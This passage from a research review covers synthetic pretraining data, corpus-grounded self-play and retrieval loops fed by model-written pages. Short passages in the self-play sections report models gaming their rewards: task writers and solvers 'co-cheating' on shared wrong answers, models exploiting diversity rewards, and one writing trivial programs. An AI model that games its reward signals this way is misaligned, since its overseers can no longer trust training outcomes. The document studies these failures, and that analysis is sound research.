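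Kang and colleagues present the rephrasing results as evidence against the claim in *Strong Model Collapse* that any synthetic data, even a 1% share, does lasting harm. The two may not conflict. In the die version of that argument, the real data comes from exactly the distribution that the test measures, whereas Kang and colleagues' real data was a raw web crawl, which was biased relative to the test.

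### Why the best share varies

A finer search with about 400 models found that the best share of rewrites was near 30%. This is a rough estimate because the search tested no shares between 20% and 50%.

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) found in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* that a much higher share of synthetic text worked best. The group, mostly from the AI company Hugging Face, generated over a trillion tokens and varied the prompt, the generator and the natural text separately. In their standard setup, they trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens and tested it on twelve benchmarks. Mixtures with from 10% to 90% synthetic text beat the best web collection, and scores peaked between 60% and 80%.

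A third trial explains much of the gap. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, used rewrites that Niklaus and colleagues had released. They trained small models at eleven different shares, fitted a formula to the results, and used it to predict the best share for larger models. The answer depended on the test:

| Trial | What the test measured | Best share of rewrites |
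|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Prediction of general text | About 30% |
| Roberts and colleagues | Prediction of general text | Up to 32% |
| Roberts and colleagues | Answers to knowledge and commonsense questions | Rises towards 77% |
| Roberts and colleagues | Mathematics and code | Reaches 100% |
| Niklaus and colleagues | Average of twelve benchmarks | 60% to 80% |

A model needs to see the full variety of web prose to predict general text well, and rewrites are less varied. Many benchmarks consist of short questions, and many rewrites look similar. Niklaus and colleagues themselves warn against confusing better data with data that resembles the test.

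SYNTH, a dataset from the French company PleIAs and its partners, shows how large this effect could be. According to *It's All Training* (2026), a model trained on SYNTH beat models trained on two web-derived collections by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests. In Niklaus and colleagues' comparison of existing datasets, however, SYNTH scored 10.0 against 13.8 for the best web collection. The two comparisons used different models and test formats, and in the first, the web-trained models still scored at chance level on one major test.

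The best share also depends on cost. Roberts and colleagues count the computation for rewriting as well as for training:

$$C = 6ND + 4N_rRD .$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters in the student, $N_r$ the number in the rewriter, $D$ the number of training tokens and $R$ the share of those tokens that are rewrites. Making a third of the data synthetic adds 22% to the total compute if the student and the rewriter are the same size, but more than triples it if the student is a tenth of the rewriter's size. This is one reason the best share for general text rose from under 10% in the smallest runs to 32% in the largest.

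The format of the rewrite matters more than the size of the generator. In Niklaus and colleagues' tests, turning pages into mathematical word problems raised the average score from 13.8 to 15.3, and tables, FAQs and tutorials also helped. Wikipedia-style paraphrase scored 13.1, slightly worse than the best web text. The gains from new formats fit the idea behind epiplexity, that a new format can make more of a text's structure learnable. Generators with 4 to 27 billion parameters gave little or no advantage over one with a billion. Kang and colleagues similarly found that rewrites from a 70-billion-parameter model were no better than those from an 8-billion-parameter model, and sometimes worse.

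Natural text is still important in most of these recipes. Without it, the score for tutorials fell from 14.3 to 12.3, although the score for word problems barely fell. Its quality matters too. In *DataOrchestra* (2026), two older rewriting methods did poorly on their own but beat plain web text when researchers added the best natural pages. Adding random pages helped less reliably.

### Expanding a small collection through its entities

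A company's internal documents or a specialist field may amount to a few books, and a model learns surprisingly little from reading them directly. One reason is that language models usually need to see a fact in many different forms before they can use it. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, addressed this with a method called EntiGraph, which expands a text in two steps:

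1. A language model lists the entities in a document, such as people, places and concepts.
2. For pairs and groups of three entities, the model writes a new text about how they relate to each other, with the document in view.

Thirty entities in a document make 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, so the generator has to write about different aspects of the document instead of repeating the summary it is most likely to produce.

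The researchers started with 265 articles and short books, about 1.3 million tokens. Using a method called EntiGraph, they had GPT-4 expand these to 455 million tokens, 350 times as many. They then trained Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, on the synthetic text. Its accuracy on 4,609 multiple-choice questions, answered without access to the source texts, rose from 39.5% to 56.2%. Each doubling of the amount of synthetic text added roughly the same number of percentage points. Training on the original texts instead made the model slightly worse, and training on simple paraphrases helped much less than EntiGraph did.

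Yang, Band and colleagues explain the gain with a small mathematical model. A document states some links between entities directly, and a student memorizes only the links it sees. If the document links A to B in one chapter and B to C in another, the generator can write out the link from A to C, which the student can then memorize. The synthetic text will eventually include every link that follows from the document, but no others.

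The model also gives the limit. Suppose each entity has $\lambda$ direct links to others on average, placed at random, with $\lambda$ above one. In a large collection, the share of all possible links that the student can ever learn is about

$$(1-\rho)^2,\quad\text{where}\quad \rho=e^{\lambda(\rho-1)}$$

and $\rho$ is the smaller solution, the chance that a chain of links from a random entity soon dies out. With three links per entity the limit is 88%, and with 1.5 it is 34%. Progress is fast at first, then slows to roughly logarithmic growth, and finally stops. The experiment was still in the logarithmic phase at 455 million tokens.

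### Information from the documents and from the generator

A student can learn facts from the documents, the generator's memory, or both. In the EntiGraph experiment, much of the new knowledge must have come from the books, because GPT-4 answered fewer questions correctly without them (51.3%) than the student trained on the text GPT-4 generated.

In *Continually self-improving AI*, a doctoral thesis that extends this work, Yang (2026) repeated the experiment with a generator about the same size as the student. Accuracy for any given amount of text was lower than with the stronger generator but rose at the same rate, so the steady improvement didn't depend on having the stronger one. With 334 million synthetic tokens, the student still beat the score GPT-4 got without the books.

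The rewriter probably contributed more on code. Roberts and colleagues used SmolLM2-1.7B, which had trained on large collections of code and mathematics, while the student's natural text consisted of educational web pages. Replacing all of that natural text with rewrites cut the student's loss on code tests from 1.04 to 0.53 bits per byte. Because the rewrites were based on the same pages, much of the improvement likely came from the rewriter's earlier training.

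A model trained partly on generated text can also surpass the model that generated it. Roberts and colleagues' largest model had about a third of its training data rewritten by SmolLM2, and it predicted text better than SmolLM2 on 10 of 16 sources with a tenth of SmolLM2's training compute. But a model trained on natural text alone with the same compute already beat SmolLM2 on six of them. The natural pages were a second source of information that wasn't subject to SmolLM2's limits.

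To see what happens without a stronger generator, Roberts and colleagues trained a rewriter on 5 billion tokens of web text from before 2023, when machine-written pages were rarer. They then trained a student of the same size on the text and its rewrites. At every size up to 3 billion parameters, this student beat the best model trained on the natural text alone, no matter how many times that model repeated the text. Apart from the researchers' instructions, all the information in the loop came from the 5 billion tokens, so the student must have extracted more from them. Yu and Xiong report a similar result for small models with limited data, where rewrites provided up to 5.2 times as many effective tokens as plain repetition.

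### Compared with retrieval

Retrieval, which gives the model the original passage when it needs it, is an alternative to training on 455 million synthetic tokens about 265 documents. On the EntiGraph questions, Llama 3 8B scored 60.4% with retrieval, about four points more than the model trained on synthetic text. Training provided 80% of the improvement that retrieval did. Combining the two raised the score to 62.6%, so training gave the model something that the retrieved passages alone didn't.

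Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Mixed Training*, reused the same books with a newer model and a different test procedure. Accuracy with EntiGraph, paraphrasing and two other methods levelled off below that of retrieval. Training on a mix of synthetic documents and synthetic questions with explained answers reached 67.0%, compared with about 65% for retrieval. Writing each document around a particular question raised accuracy to about 68%. Across three collections and two models, the trained models beat retrieval in five of six cases, and combining training with retrieval gave an average relative gain of 9.1% over retrieval alone.

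The comparison favors training in that the best synthetic text came from a 70-billion-parameter generator, while the retrieval system used an 8-billion-parameter model to read the passages. The questions named the article and its author, and in the original experiment the retrieval system found the right article more than 99% of the time. GPT-4 answered 86% correctly when given the whole article, so the smaller model was mostly limited by how well it could use what it read.

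The synthetic questions seem to have taught a way of recalling and reasoning about facts as well as the facts themselves. When Han and colleagues replaced the questions about the books with questions about medical records, the mixture of questions and documents still worked better than synthetic documents alone, though not as well as it did with questions about the books.

For a self-training loop, the most important difference is that synthetic training puts the books' contents into the model's weights, where they can influence everything the model later writes, including the next training set. The same is true of the generator's mistakes, and removing their effects from a trained model is much harder than replacing a faulty page in a retrieval index.

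### Errors in the rewrites

Yang, Band and colleagues read a few of the books, checked some of the generated text against them and found no factual errors. The later thesis reports a more systematic check of 150 sentences. About half were subjective, such as interpretations of a character's motives. Of the remaining 70 or so, 94% were supported by the source. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 99%.

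Errors are more common when the generator is a model that learned from the same limited data. Yang tested this by training a model, without help from a stronger one, to write new documents related to existing ones. Factual errors appeared in 1.8% of the real documents, compared with 15.1% of the synthetic documents at the smaller of two scales and 8.7% at the larger. If a third of a training set were synthetic documents with the 8.7% error rate and the rest were real, about 4% of the documents would contain errors, more than twice the rate in real text.

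Generator errors do more harm when they repeat. If a generator gets a date wrong in one text out of twenty, the student will train on the right date far more often. But EntiGraph produces hundreds of tokens for every original one, and a generator that misinterprets a passage may repeat the error every time. The student would then train on many variations of the error and perhaps one correct version, or none if the original isn't in the training mix.

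Rewriting can also make a model overconfident. If every training question comes with a well-supported answer, the model learns always to give one. The SYNTH developers therefore made 20% of their generated examples end in a refusal, a correction or an expression of doubt.

### Rare material and style

Some details disappear because rewrites are short. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), web pages averaged 1,243 tokens, while their Wikipedia-style rewrites averaged 708, with a maximum of 1,024. Part of the difference may be menus and repetition, but a generator that has to shorten a page will probably keep the main point and drop unusual details. Several rewrites of the same page might recover some of these details if they don't all omit the same ones.

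Other facts are lost when developers choose the source documents. SYNTH contains almost 80 billion tokens based on fewer than 60,000 Wikipedia articles. It uses every section of the 10,000 articles that Wikipedia's editors rank as most important, but only the opening summaries of the next 40,000. According to *It's All Training*, the resulting models were weak on tests that reward broad web knowledge because the source collection was limited. Generating more text from the same articles wouldn't fix this. In the EntiGraph model, facts with few links to other facts are also among the last that a student learns.

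Kang and colleagues found that synthetic text used a slightly narrower range of words than web pages. The effect on average performance was small, as one would expect if the missing words are rare. This small effect doesn't show that losing those words would be harmless over many rounds of training.

Changes in style are easier to measure. Niklaus and colleagues asked several small models for word problems and checked 10,000 outputs from each. Of Qwen 3's outputs, 7,619 began with the word "Problem", while SmolLM2's had 1,897 different openings. In a smaller sample, Qwen 3 always wrote a complete solution and SmolLM2 did so only 68% of the time. Even so, student models learned more from SmolLM2's output. Student models trained on synthetic formats also did worse on some tests of common sense, but adding natural text restored much of this ability.

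Careful rewriting may limit these changes. Yu and Xiong report that their rewrites kept the overall distribution of the source text instead of collapsing toward one style. Unlike most of the simpler pipelines, their method explicitly rewards faithfulness.

### From one generation to many

Kang and colleagues studied a single round of training and say that effects over many generations remain untested. A harmful loop can look safe after one round. When Nakamura and colleagues' smaller model trained on its own continuations of 64-token passages, its average score fell by 0.1 points after one round and 0.9 after three. GPT-4o picked the generated text over real training text in 19% of comparisons in the first round and 13% in the third.

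The mixture equation gives a rough estimate of what might happen if developers repeated the recipes from the large trials, using each student as the next generator. It treats rewrites as ordinary model output, which is somewhat pessimistic because they also contain information from the documents. After three generations, 4% of the first generator's error would remain with one third synthetic data, and 34% with 70% synthetic data. A systematic error that every generation adds again would level off at 1.5 and 3.3 times its one-round size, respectively. A single trial would therefore underestimate the eventual damage, especially for the high synthetic shares that do best on benchmarks.

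Later generators preserve more minor facts if they rewrite the original pages rather than earlier generators' output. Suppose a minor fact survives a rewrite 90% of the time. Each batch rewritten from the original pages will include about 90% of such facts, but if each generation rewrites the previous one's output, only about 35% will be left after ten rounds.

A strong generator can't sustain a long loop either. GPT-4 provided outside signal to an 8-billion-parameter student, but that signal runs out as the student catches up, and the developers of the most capable model have no stronger model to learn from. Roberts and colleagues' experiment with a rewriter the same size as the student is closer to those developers' situation, but it doesn't show what happens when the student becomes the next rewriter.

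## Self-play experiments that draw their tasks from documents

The rewriting trials stopped after one round, whereas self-play repeats the loop hundreds of times in a single run. In each round, a language model writes tasks, attempts them and trains on the results. AlphaZero learned chess through self-play, but most subjects have no rules that determine whether an answer is correct, so several groups have drawn the tasks from documents.

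### Why self-play stalls without documents

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, made two copies of one pretrained model and gave them no outside data. One copy, the Challenger, writes mathematics problems. The other, the Solver, answers them. Each round goes as follows:

1. The Challenger writes a problem and the Solver answers it ten times.
2. The Solver's most common answer becomes the pseudo-label, which training treats as correct.
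3. The Challenger earns a reward of $1-2\,|\hat p-\tfrac12|$, minus a penalty for repetitive problems. Here $\hat p$ is the share of answers that match the pseudo-label, so the reward is highest when half of them match.
4. The trained Challenger writes 8,000 new problems. The Solver trains on those where between three and seven of its ten answers match the pseudo-label.

The last step selects problems at the edge of the Solver's ability, where a majority vote is least reliable. If four of ten answers are 12 and the other six are all different, training rewards 12 whether or not it is right.

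Huang and colleagues checked the pseudo-labels for 200 problems from each round against GPT-4o's answers and found them right 79% of the time in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. In a second check, with Gemini's answers as the reference, accuracy fell from 71% to 49% over the same three rounds and to 42% in a fourth. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) reports a similar decline in a comparable loop, from 83% to 65% over five rounds, measured against human-verified answers. In *AERO* (2026), majority votes were right only 35% of the time by the fifth round.

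Part of this decline comes from harder problems. R-Zero's first-round Solver got 59% of the first-round problems right but only 47% of the third-round ones. The third-round Solver scored 61% on the first-round problems, so the Solver hadn't become worse. But more than a third of the answers it was now training on were wrong.

Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong labels are the main reason the loop stalls. The average mathematics score of a model with 4 billion parameters rose from 42.6 to 49.1 over three rounds, then dropped to 46.5 in the fourth. A model with 0.6 billion parameters peaked sooner, after the first round, when 71% of its pseudo-labels were still right, while the larger model kept improving until its pseudo-label accuracy had fallen to 49%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models lost variety or amplified their own biases.

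In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) reran R-Zero and found direct evidence of lost variety. A diversity measure based on distinct two-word phrases fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps. It then rose, but only because the problems had become extremely long. Long problems contain more distinct phrases and are harder to solve, so diversity and difficulty appeared to improve even though the problems were no better.

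An automatic checker solves the problem of wrong answers but does not make the tasks more varied. In Absolute Zero, a 2025 system from Andrew Zhao and colleagues, a model writes small programming tasks and a computer runs the code to find the right answers. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) note in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* that the model still tended to write trivial programs that return their input unchanged.

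The two copies in R-Zero also start with the same knowledge, and results got worse when Huang and colleagues used a single model for both roles. Performance peaked after one round, and by the third only 33% of the pseudo-labels were correct. The team suspects that a model is overconfident about problems it wrote itself.

### How SPICE turns a document into a task

SPICE, the corpus-grounded system from Liu and colleagues, also uses one model for both roles, but only the Challenger sees the documents. One iteration has six steps:

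1. The system draws passages of up to 5,992 tokens from a collection of 20,000 mathematical and general web documents.
2. As the Challenger, the model reads a passage and writes a question with an answer taken from it. The question is either multiple choice or has a short answer that a program can compare. The model gets up to 1,024 attempts to produce one in a valid format.
3. As the Reasoner, the same model answers the question eight times without seeing the passage.
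4. A program compares these answers with the Challenger's reference answer, and each match earns the Reasoner a point.
5. The Challenger earns a reward that depends on the share $p$ of matching answers.
6. Training updates the shared weights with the results from both roles.

The Challenger's reward is

$$r_C=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\big(p(1-p)-0.25\big)^2}{0.02}\right).$$

The Challenger's reward peaks at 1 when the Reasoner answers a question correctly half the time. The reward is 0.82 for a question the Reasoner gets right six times out of eight, 0.37 for seven times out of eight, and only 0.04 for a question it always or never gets right. As the Reasoner improves, questions it used to get right about half the time become too easy and their reward falls, so the Challenger has to write harder ones.

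Liu and colleagues show how this changed the questions the Challenger wrote from one passage about the scale of the solar system. At step 50, it asked for the Moon's diameter, which the passage states. At step 480, it invented a planet whose moon exactly covers its star during an eclipse, gave the moon's size and distance, and asked how far away the star was.

The reference answer to the second question is a distance that the passage gives for the Earth and the Sun. The Challenger had to infer that it also fits the invented planet. The inference was right in this case, since the geometry gives 149.7 million kilometers and the closest option was 149.6 million. But as questions get harder, their correctness depends more on the model's reasoning and less on the text. A question with a wrong reference answer can still earn the full reward if half of the Reasoner's answers match it. Drawing answers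 from documents is therefore a stronger guarantee of correctness early in training than late.

### How much the documents contribute

The table shows average scores on eleven tests of mathematics and general reasoning. In the "Stronger Challenger" column, a fixed 32-billion-parameter model wrote the questions.

| Model | Before training | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | Stronger Challenger | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
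| Qwen3-4B | 35.8 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 43.0 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.0 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 45.6 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 21.0 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 28.2 | 32.4 |

SPICE outperformed its rivals with all four models, but it differs from them in more than the documents, so a comparison that removed only the documents is more informative about their effect. Qwen3-4B started at 35.8 and reached 43.9 with the corpus (slightly below the 44.9 in the main results) and 40.7 without it. About 60% of the improvement therefore remained without the documents.

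The Challenger's reward, which shapes the questions it draws from the documents, mattered at least as much. When Liu and colleagues kept the documents but switched to Absolute Zero's reward, which is higher the more often the Reasoner fails, the score was again only 40.7.

The choice of documents also affected what the model got better at. With only mathematical pages, it averaged 53.4 on mathematics and 29.8 on general reasoning, compared with 44.4 and 37.0 with only general pages. This is good evidence that the documents influence what the model learns, but the tests measure reasoning more than recall, so they can't show how many of the documents' facts it learned.

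### The invisible leash

Some researchers use the phrase "invisible leash" for the limit on what a model can learn from its own output. Such training can strengthen only what the model already produces. Suppose a model would write a certain kind of task once in a million attempts. A run that collects 2,400 tasks has a 0.24% chance of including one, and a task that never appears can't earn a reward. The model may be quite likely to write the same kind of task if it has just read a passage on the subject.

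Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) write in *SPADE* that an external corpus "lengthens that leash". This is a modest claim, because it means the corpus loosens the limit without removing it. Their system, a successor to SPICE, uses documents to write small interactive worlds instead of single questions.

As the Environment Designer, the model reads a passage and writes a Python program that a player can act in over several turns. The program keeps track of the situation, responds to each action and awards points. It might hide a setting that the player has to find by running tests. The Designer also writes a hint that gives a useful strategy but not the answer. The same model then plays the environment 16 times with the hint and 16 times without it, and the Designer's reward includes the gap

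$$r_D=\bar r_{\text{with hint}}-\bar r_{\text{without hint}} .$$

In one example, the average score was 0.30 without the hint and 0.65 with it, a gap of 0.35. A gap this large means that the task is possible but that the model hasn't mastered it. Trivial and impossible tasks both give a gap near zero. The gap makes up 40% of the final reward, and the rest is a bonus for environments that the player wins 40% to 60% of the time.

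The documents have a narrower role here than in SPICE. They influence what an environment is about, but the Designer's own code determines whether the player succeeded. Running that code gives consistent scores, which may still be incorrect.

Even in this narrower role, the documents greatly increased the variety of environments. The researchers measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many effectively different items a collection contains. It equals the size of the collection if the items have nothing in common, and one if they are all identical. The score per environment was 0.68 with the corpus, or 68 effectively different environments in every hundred, and 0.04 without it. The run without documents once produced the same rotating-maze task 41 times in a row.

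The effect on performance was smaller and depended on the other parts of the system. These are average scores on eight tests of mathematics, science, programming and reasoning, for a model with 30 billion parameters:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 50.2 |
| Full SPADE | 58.3 |
| No documents | 53.5 |
| No memory of earlier environments | 53.2 |
| Documents, but no Designer training and no memory | 40.5 |
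| Documents, with all environments written in advance by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 |

Removing the memory, which lets the Designer build on earlier environments that taught the player something, hurt results about as much as removing the documents. Variety alone was not enough to improve the model. The version with documents but without Designer training or memory produced environments as varied as the full system's, at 0.70 on the same measure, but the model ended up almost ten points worse than before training.

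These scores come from each version's best checkpoint, so they probably understate what the documents contribute. The version without documents peaked around step 111, long before the series of identical mazes, and its later scores fell below the starting level on some tests. The full system was still performing at its best late in the 400-step run. Liu and colleagues cite a similar result by Ivison (2026), who found that a task writer without documents ended up producing only a handful of nearly identical programs. Rewards for diversity failed because the model learned to exploit them, and of the remedies, adding an external corpus worked the longest.

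Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the Designer can't write an environment more complex than its base model can express. The average gain grew from 5.2 points with 4 billion parameters to 8.1 with 30 billion, which fits this limit but could have other explanations. They also haven't proved that the hint gap leads to the best sequence of tasks. Their benchmarks measure performance on fixed tests, not open-ended growth.

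Much more capable models also produce tasks with limited variety when they have no examples to work from. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026), several such models each wrote 1,000 tasks without examples. DeepSeek-V4 produced the most varied set, with a Vendi score of only 12.0, and GPT-5.5 scored 11.1. With 175 existing tasks as seeds, the best method reached 29.1. The seeds themselves scored 20.0, so the generated tasks were more varied than their source, although a set of 1,000 has more room for variety than a set of 175.

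### Self-play with a search tool

SPICE and SPADE give the model randomly drawn passages. Other systems let the model search for passages itself, so it can follow a subject across several documents.

*Search Self-play* (2025) starts from a known answer. The task writer looks for evidence about it and then writes a question that takes a set number of searches to solve. Its instructions require every step to rest on information it found and the question to have only one answer. A solver then has to find that answer by searching. Since the answer comes from a list prepared in advance, the model can't make one up, but *SearchMaster* (2026) points out that the list restricts what the system can explore.

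*Dr. Zero* (2026) does not use the list. Its task writer searches freely, writes both the question and its answer, and gets a higher reward for questions that the solver finds challenging. The paper reports that the resulting search agents can match or exceed strong systems trained on curated questions, but Liu, Qi and colleagues count it among the systems whose performance peaks early and then declines. *SearchMaster* adds that a question can have a low success rate without requiring any real search, so difficulty is a crude guide to a task's usefulness.

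These systems keep documents available while the solver answers, so training mostly improves search. The results are therefore more relevant to whether a model can find and use a source than to whether documents can correct errors in what it has learned.

A search tool also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Suppose the task writer misreads a page and records that a bridge opened in 1932 instead of 1923. The solver then trains on the wrong date. When the task writer repeats the mistake in another question about that page, the solver sometimes gives the same wrong answer. The system counts these matches as successes, so it rewards the faulty question as suitably difficult.

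*False Frontiers* (2026) calls this pattern "co-cheating" and measures how often both roles agree on a wrong answer. This false agreement rose along with the training signal. Generating six more answers to label each candidate removed only part of the problem. The paper proposes dividing the documents into two groups and training a separate solver on each. Each solver then answers questions about the group it didn't train on, so its answers can't reward a misreading it learned from the same page. This would not prevent rewards for a misconception that both solvers already had from their original training.

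### Open-ended tasks and small amounts of human data

Essays and advice have no single correct answer for a program to check against, so *SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) uses the source document to make a grading guide. One copy of the model writes a task from the document, and a second answers it after several rounds of retrieval. A third, frozen copy reads the document, writes criteria for a good answer and grades the response against them.

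In tests on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the method raised scores on open-ended tasks by up to 10.4 points and did at least as well as training on about 9,000 curated prompts. It also raised scores on short factual questions, which weren't part of the training, by up to 13.8 points.

This judge has access to the source document, unlike a model that only grades itself. Kwan and colleagues still identify the quality of the criteria as the bottleneck. A document may establish what happened in a war but not what makes a good essay about it, so the judge relies on its original training for that part of the grade.

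Human-written questions can also keep self-play from drifting, and a few thousand may be enough. Yu, Liang and colleagues built R-Few by adding 1% to 5% of a 232,000-example collection to an R-Zero loop. The Challenger receives up to five human examples before it generates a problem. The Solver trains on both human and generated problems, with extra weight on the human ones.

| Training method | Average score, Qwen3-4B | Average score, Qwen3-8B |
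|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, about 2,300 human examples | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, about 11,600 human examples | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| SPICE | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| All 232,000 human examples, no self-play | 54.3 | 56.0 |

The comparison with SPICE is approximate, because Yu and colleagues took its scores from the SPICE paper instead of running SPICE themselves. Still, a small set of good questions and a large set of raw documents seem to help by similar amounts. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from keeping the tasks varied and sensible, which doesn't require a lot of new information.

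In R-Few, the length and variety of the problems stayed steady while R-Zero's deteriorated. Yu and colleagues write that their method "delays the performance plateau", but they don't claim that it removes the plateau. The Solver trained for only 100 steps, so the experiment can't show how long the delay would last.

### Whether a fixed collection runs out

Liu, Qi and colleagues argue that adding a fixed corpus isn't a lasting solution. In terms of epiplexity, the measure of learnable structure, a self-play loop keeps improving only if each round produces data with something left for the current model to learn. They set out three requirements:

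- The task writer and the judge have to improve along with the solver. Otherwise the tasks become too easy and the judgements unreliable.
- The model needs more capacity over time, through more parameters or longer reasoning. Otherwise it can't absorb what harder tasks could teach it.
- The system has to look for new information that fits its current weaknesses. It could search for documents about questions that the solver keeps getting wrong, for example.

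On the third point, they classify SPICE as a system that samples from a fixed corpus and say that this amounts to fine-tuning on the corpus. But they also accept that the same document can support progressively harder questions, and they cite SPICE as evidence. Both can be true if a document is useful only for a limited time, though how long remains an open question.

Their experiments don't answer it, because they used a coding loop without documents. The amount of learnable information in the generated tasks fluctuated sharply from round to round and didn't grow steadily. This supports their diagnosis of ordinary self-play, but not their prediction about a fixed corpus. They also caution that epiplexity is a new measure that few researchers have validated.

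By its published settings, SPICE drew 128 passages in each of 640 iterations, or about 82,000 in total, roughly four for every document in its collection. Almost every document would have come up at least once. Whether this came close to exhausting the documents depends on how many useful questions each one can support. With 50 per document, the collection would contain a million questions, and the run would have used about 8% of them. With only five, random draws would have covered more than half, and the loop might soon have started to slow down.

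SPADE drew less heavily on its 15,000 documents. Its 400-step run on games needed about 2,400 environments, fewer than one for every six documents.

These figures also give some support to the claim that documents are nearly inexhaustible. SPICE's passages came from 20,000 documents, a tiny part of the web, and were enough for steady improvement throughout the run. A loop that could draw on billions of pages would probably run into other limits first, such as the kinds of question its task writer can produce. Repeating the experiment with 200 documents would be an easy way to see what happens when the documents run out, because each one would come up about 400 times.

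Long sequences of models are harder to test. SPICE, SPADE and R-Few each follow one model through one run. Each update technically begins a new generation, but it changes the weights only slightly, and the model keeps most of what it learned from human text before self-play. Errors in the reference answers would have far more time to build up if a company spent years training each new model on the tasks and answers of the previous one.

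The tests would also have to cover more than reasoning. Most evidence from self-play consists of benchmark scores, which can rise while a model drifts, as they did for Pythia-6.9B.

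## Simulations of retrieval from sources that contain model output

Unlike self-play, which changes a model's weights at every step, retrieval can create a loop while the weights stay fixed. A model answers a question from search results, someone publishes the answer as an article, a crawler adds it to the index, and the next search on the same question returns the article along with older pages.

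One turn of the retrieval loop takes only as long as a crawler needs to find a new page. The loop is also easy to simulate because no model has to be trained. Four studies have simulated all or part of it, and in all four the researchers added only model-written text to the index. The share of human text therefore fell by design, which limits what the results can show about a web where people keep publishing.

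### Human text disappears from the results

*Spiral of Silence* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) used 200 questions from each of four question-answering datasets and an index that at first held only human-written text. Five language models, including GPT-3.5, each wrote a 100-word background document on every question without search results, and the researchers added these documents to the index. In each later round, the models received the top five search results for a question and wrote new documents, which also went into the index. The researchers removed phrases that revealed a model had written the text, such as "As an AI language model", and kept the search methods the same throughout.

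As soon as the first batch was added, the five model-written documents per question filled between 65% and 86% of the top five places with search methods that compare meaning. With BM25, a standard keyword-matching method, they filled 20% to 58%. After ten rounds, human text made up less than 10% of the top 50 results, partly because the index by then contained 50 model-written documents on each question, enough to fill all 50 places.

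The search results also got worse. Between the first round and the last, the share of questions with a correct answer in the top five results fell by an average of 21% on one dataset and 19% on another. Yet the models' answers stayed about as accurate.

Chen and colleagues explain this by separating the questions the models answered correctly from those they got wrong. For the first group, nearly all of the top five documents eventually contained the right answer. For the second, almost none did. Early on, many questions in the second group still had a correct document in the top five, which the model failed to use but a better model or a careful person might have found. The loop removed that chance without changing the score, and in later rounds fewer than 1% of the questions switched between right and wrong.

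Stronger models didn't prevent this. In a separate run with keyword search, the researchers started with a model of half a billion parameters and worked up to GPT-3.5. Answer accuracy rose from 29.5% to 33.7% on one dataset and from 35.5% to 44.2% on another, but the share of human-written texts in the top five results fell from 78% to 6% on the first and from 87% to 19% on the second.

They also tried two filters on the search results. The first used a detector to remove documents that looked model-written. On one dataset, human text still made up more than 30% of the top five results after ten rounds with this filter, whereas without a filter it had nearly vanished within a few rounds. But the detector probably removed useful human pages as well, and answer accuracy fell on all four datasets, by more than 14% on one.

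The second filter replaced documents whose wording overlapped too much with the rest of the top five. It maintained or improved accuracy but preserved only a little of the human text. Because it compared short word sequences, several documents could pass by giving the same answer in different words. With both filters, the human share was still falling when the simulation ended.

### Answers that converge on one list

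In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) studied 1,019 questions that have no single right answer. Most call for a comparison of named entities, such as "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?" The rest are editorial questions, such as how to improve one's personal branding. Druck and Smith have a commercial interest in the subject because they both work for Graphite Growth, a marketing firm that tracks how AI systems answer such questions. They have released their raw data.

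Each simulation began with pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had actually cited for the question. In every round, the model answered the question ten times from its current references. It then expanded one or more of the answers into online articles, under instructions not to change the content. Druck and Smith call these articles self-authored references. The three designs differ in how the articles entered the loop:

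- In *Replace All*, ten new articles replaced all the references in every round. This is the retrieval version of the replacement rule for training data.
- In *Replace One*, one article replaced one original reference per round, until no originals were left.
- In *Search*, one article per round joined a growing pool that also kept the originals, and a search picked the ten most relevant passages. This is closer to accumulation, and Druck and Smith consider it their most realistic design.

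They counted an entity question as collapsed when all ten answers in a round named exactly the same entities. An editorial question counted as collapsed when GPT-5.2 judged every sampled pair of answers to be paraphrases of each other. The table shows the results for GPT-5.2 Chat on 101 entity questions and 57 editorial ones:

| Design | Entity questions collapsed at start | At end | Editorial questions collapsed at start | At end |
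|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All, 10 rounds | 3% | 88% | 30% | 91% |
| Replace One, 20 rounds | 3% | 88% | 21% | 95% |
| Search, 30 rounds | 2% | 77% | 32% | 75% |

In Replace One, Gemini 3 Pro collapsed on 80% of entity questions and 69% of editorial questions, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 collapsed on 92% and 98%. The largest experiment ran the Search design with GPT-5.2 on another 844 questions, and about three quarters collapsed. Across all 1,528 simulations, 1,216 (79.6%) ended in collapse, but only about 8% were already collapsed in the first round.

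As a control, Druck and Smith ran the loop without adding any self-authored articles. The answers varied only as much as random sampling would explain, and no collapse occurred. This means repeated questioning alone doesn't cause the effect, but they describe the control briefly and give no figures.

The Twitch question is an example of collapse. In the first ten answers, Kai Cenat appeared every time, xQc five times and Squeezie twice. By the fifth round of Replace One, every streamer appeared either in all ten answers or in none. xQc was in all of them, while Ninja, who had appeared often at first, was gone. Nine separate runs of the same question ended with different lists, so which streamers remained depended partly on chance. Even entities that had been in every initial answer dropped out about 7% to 10% of the time.

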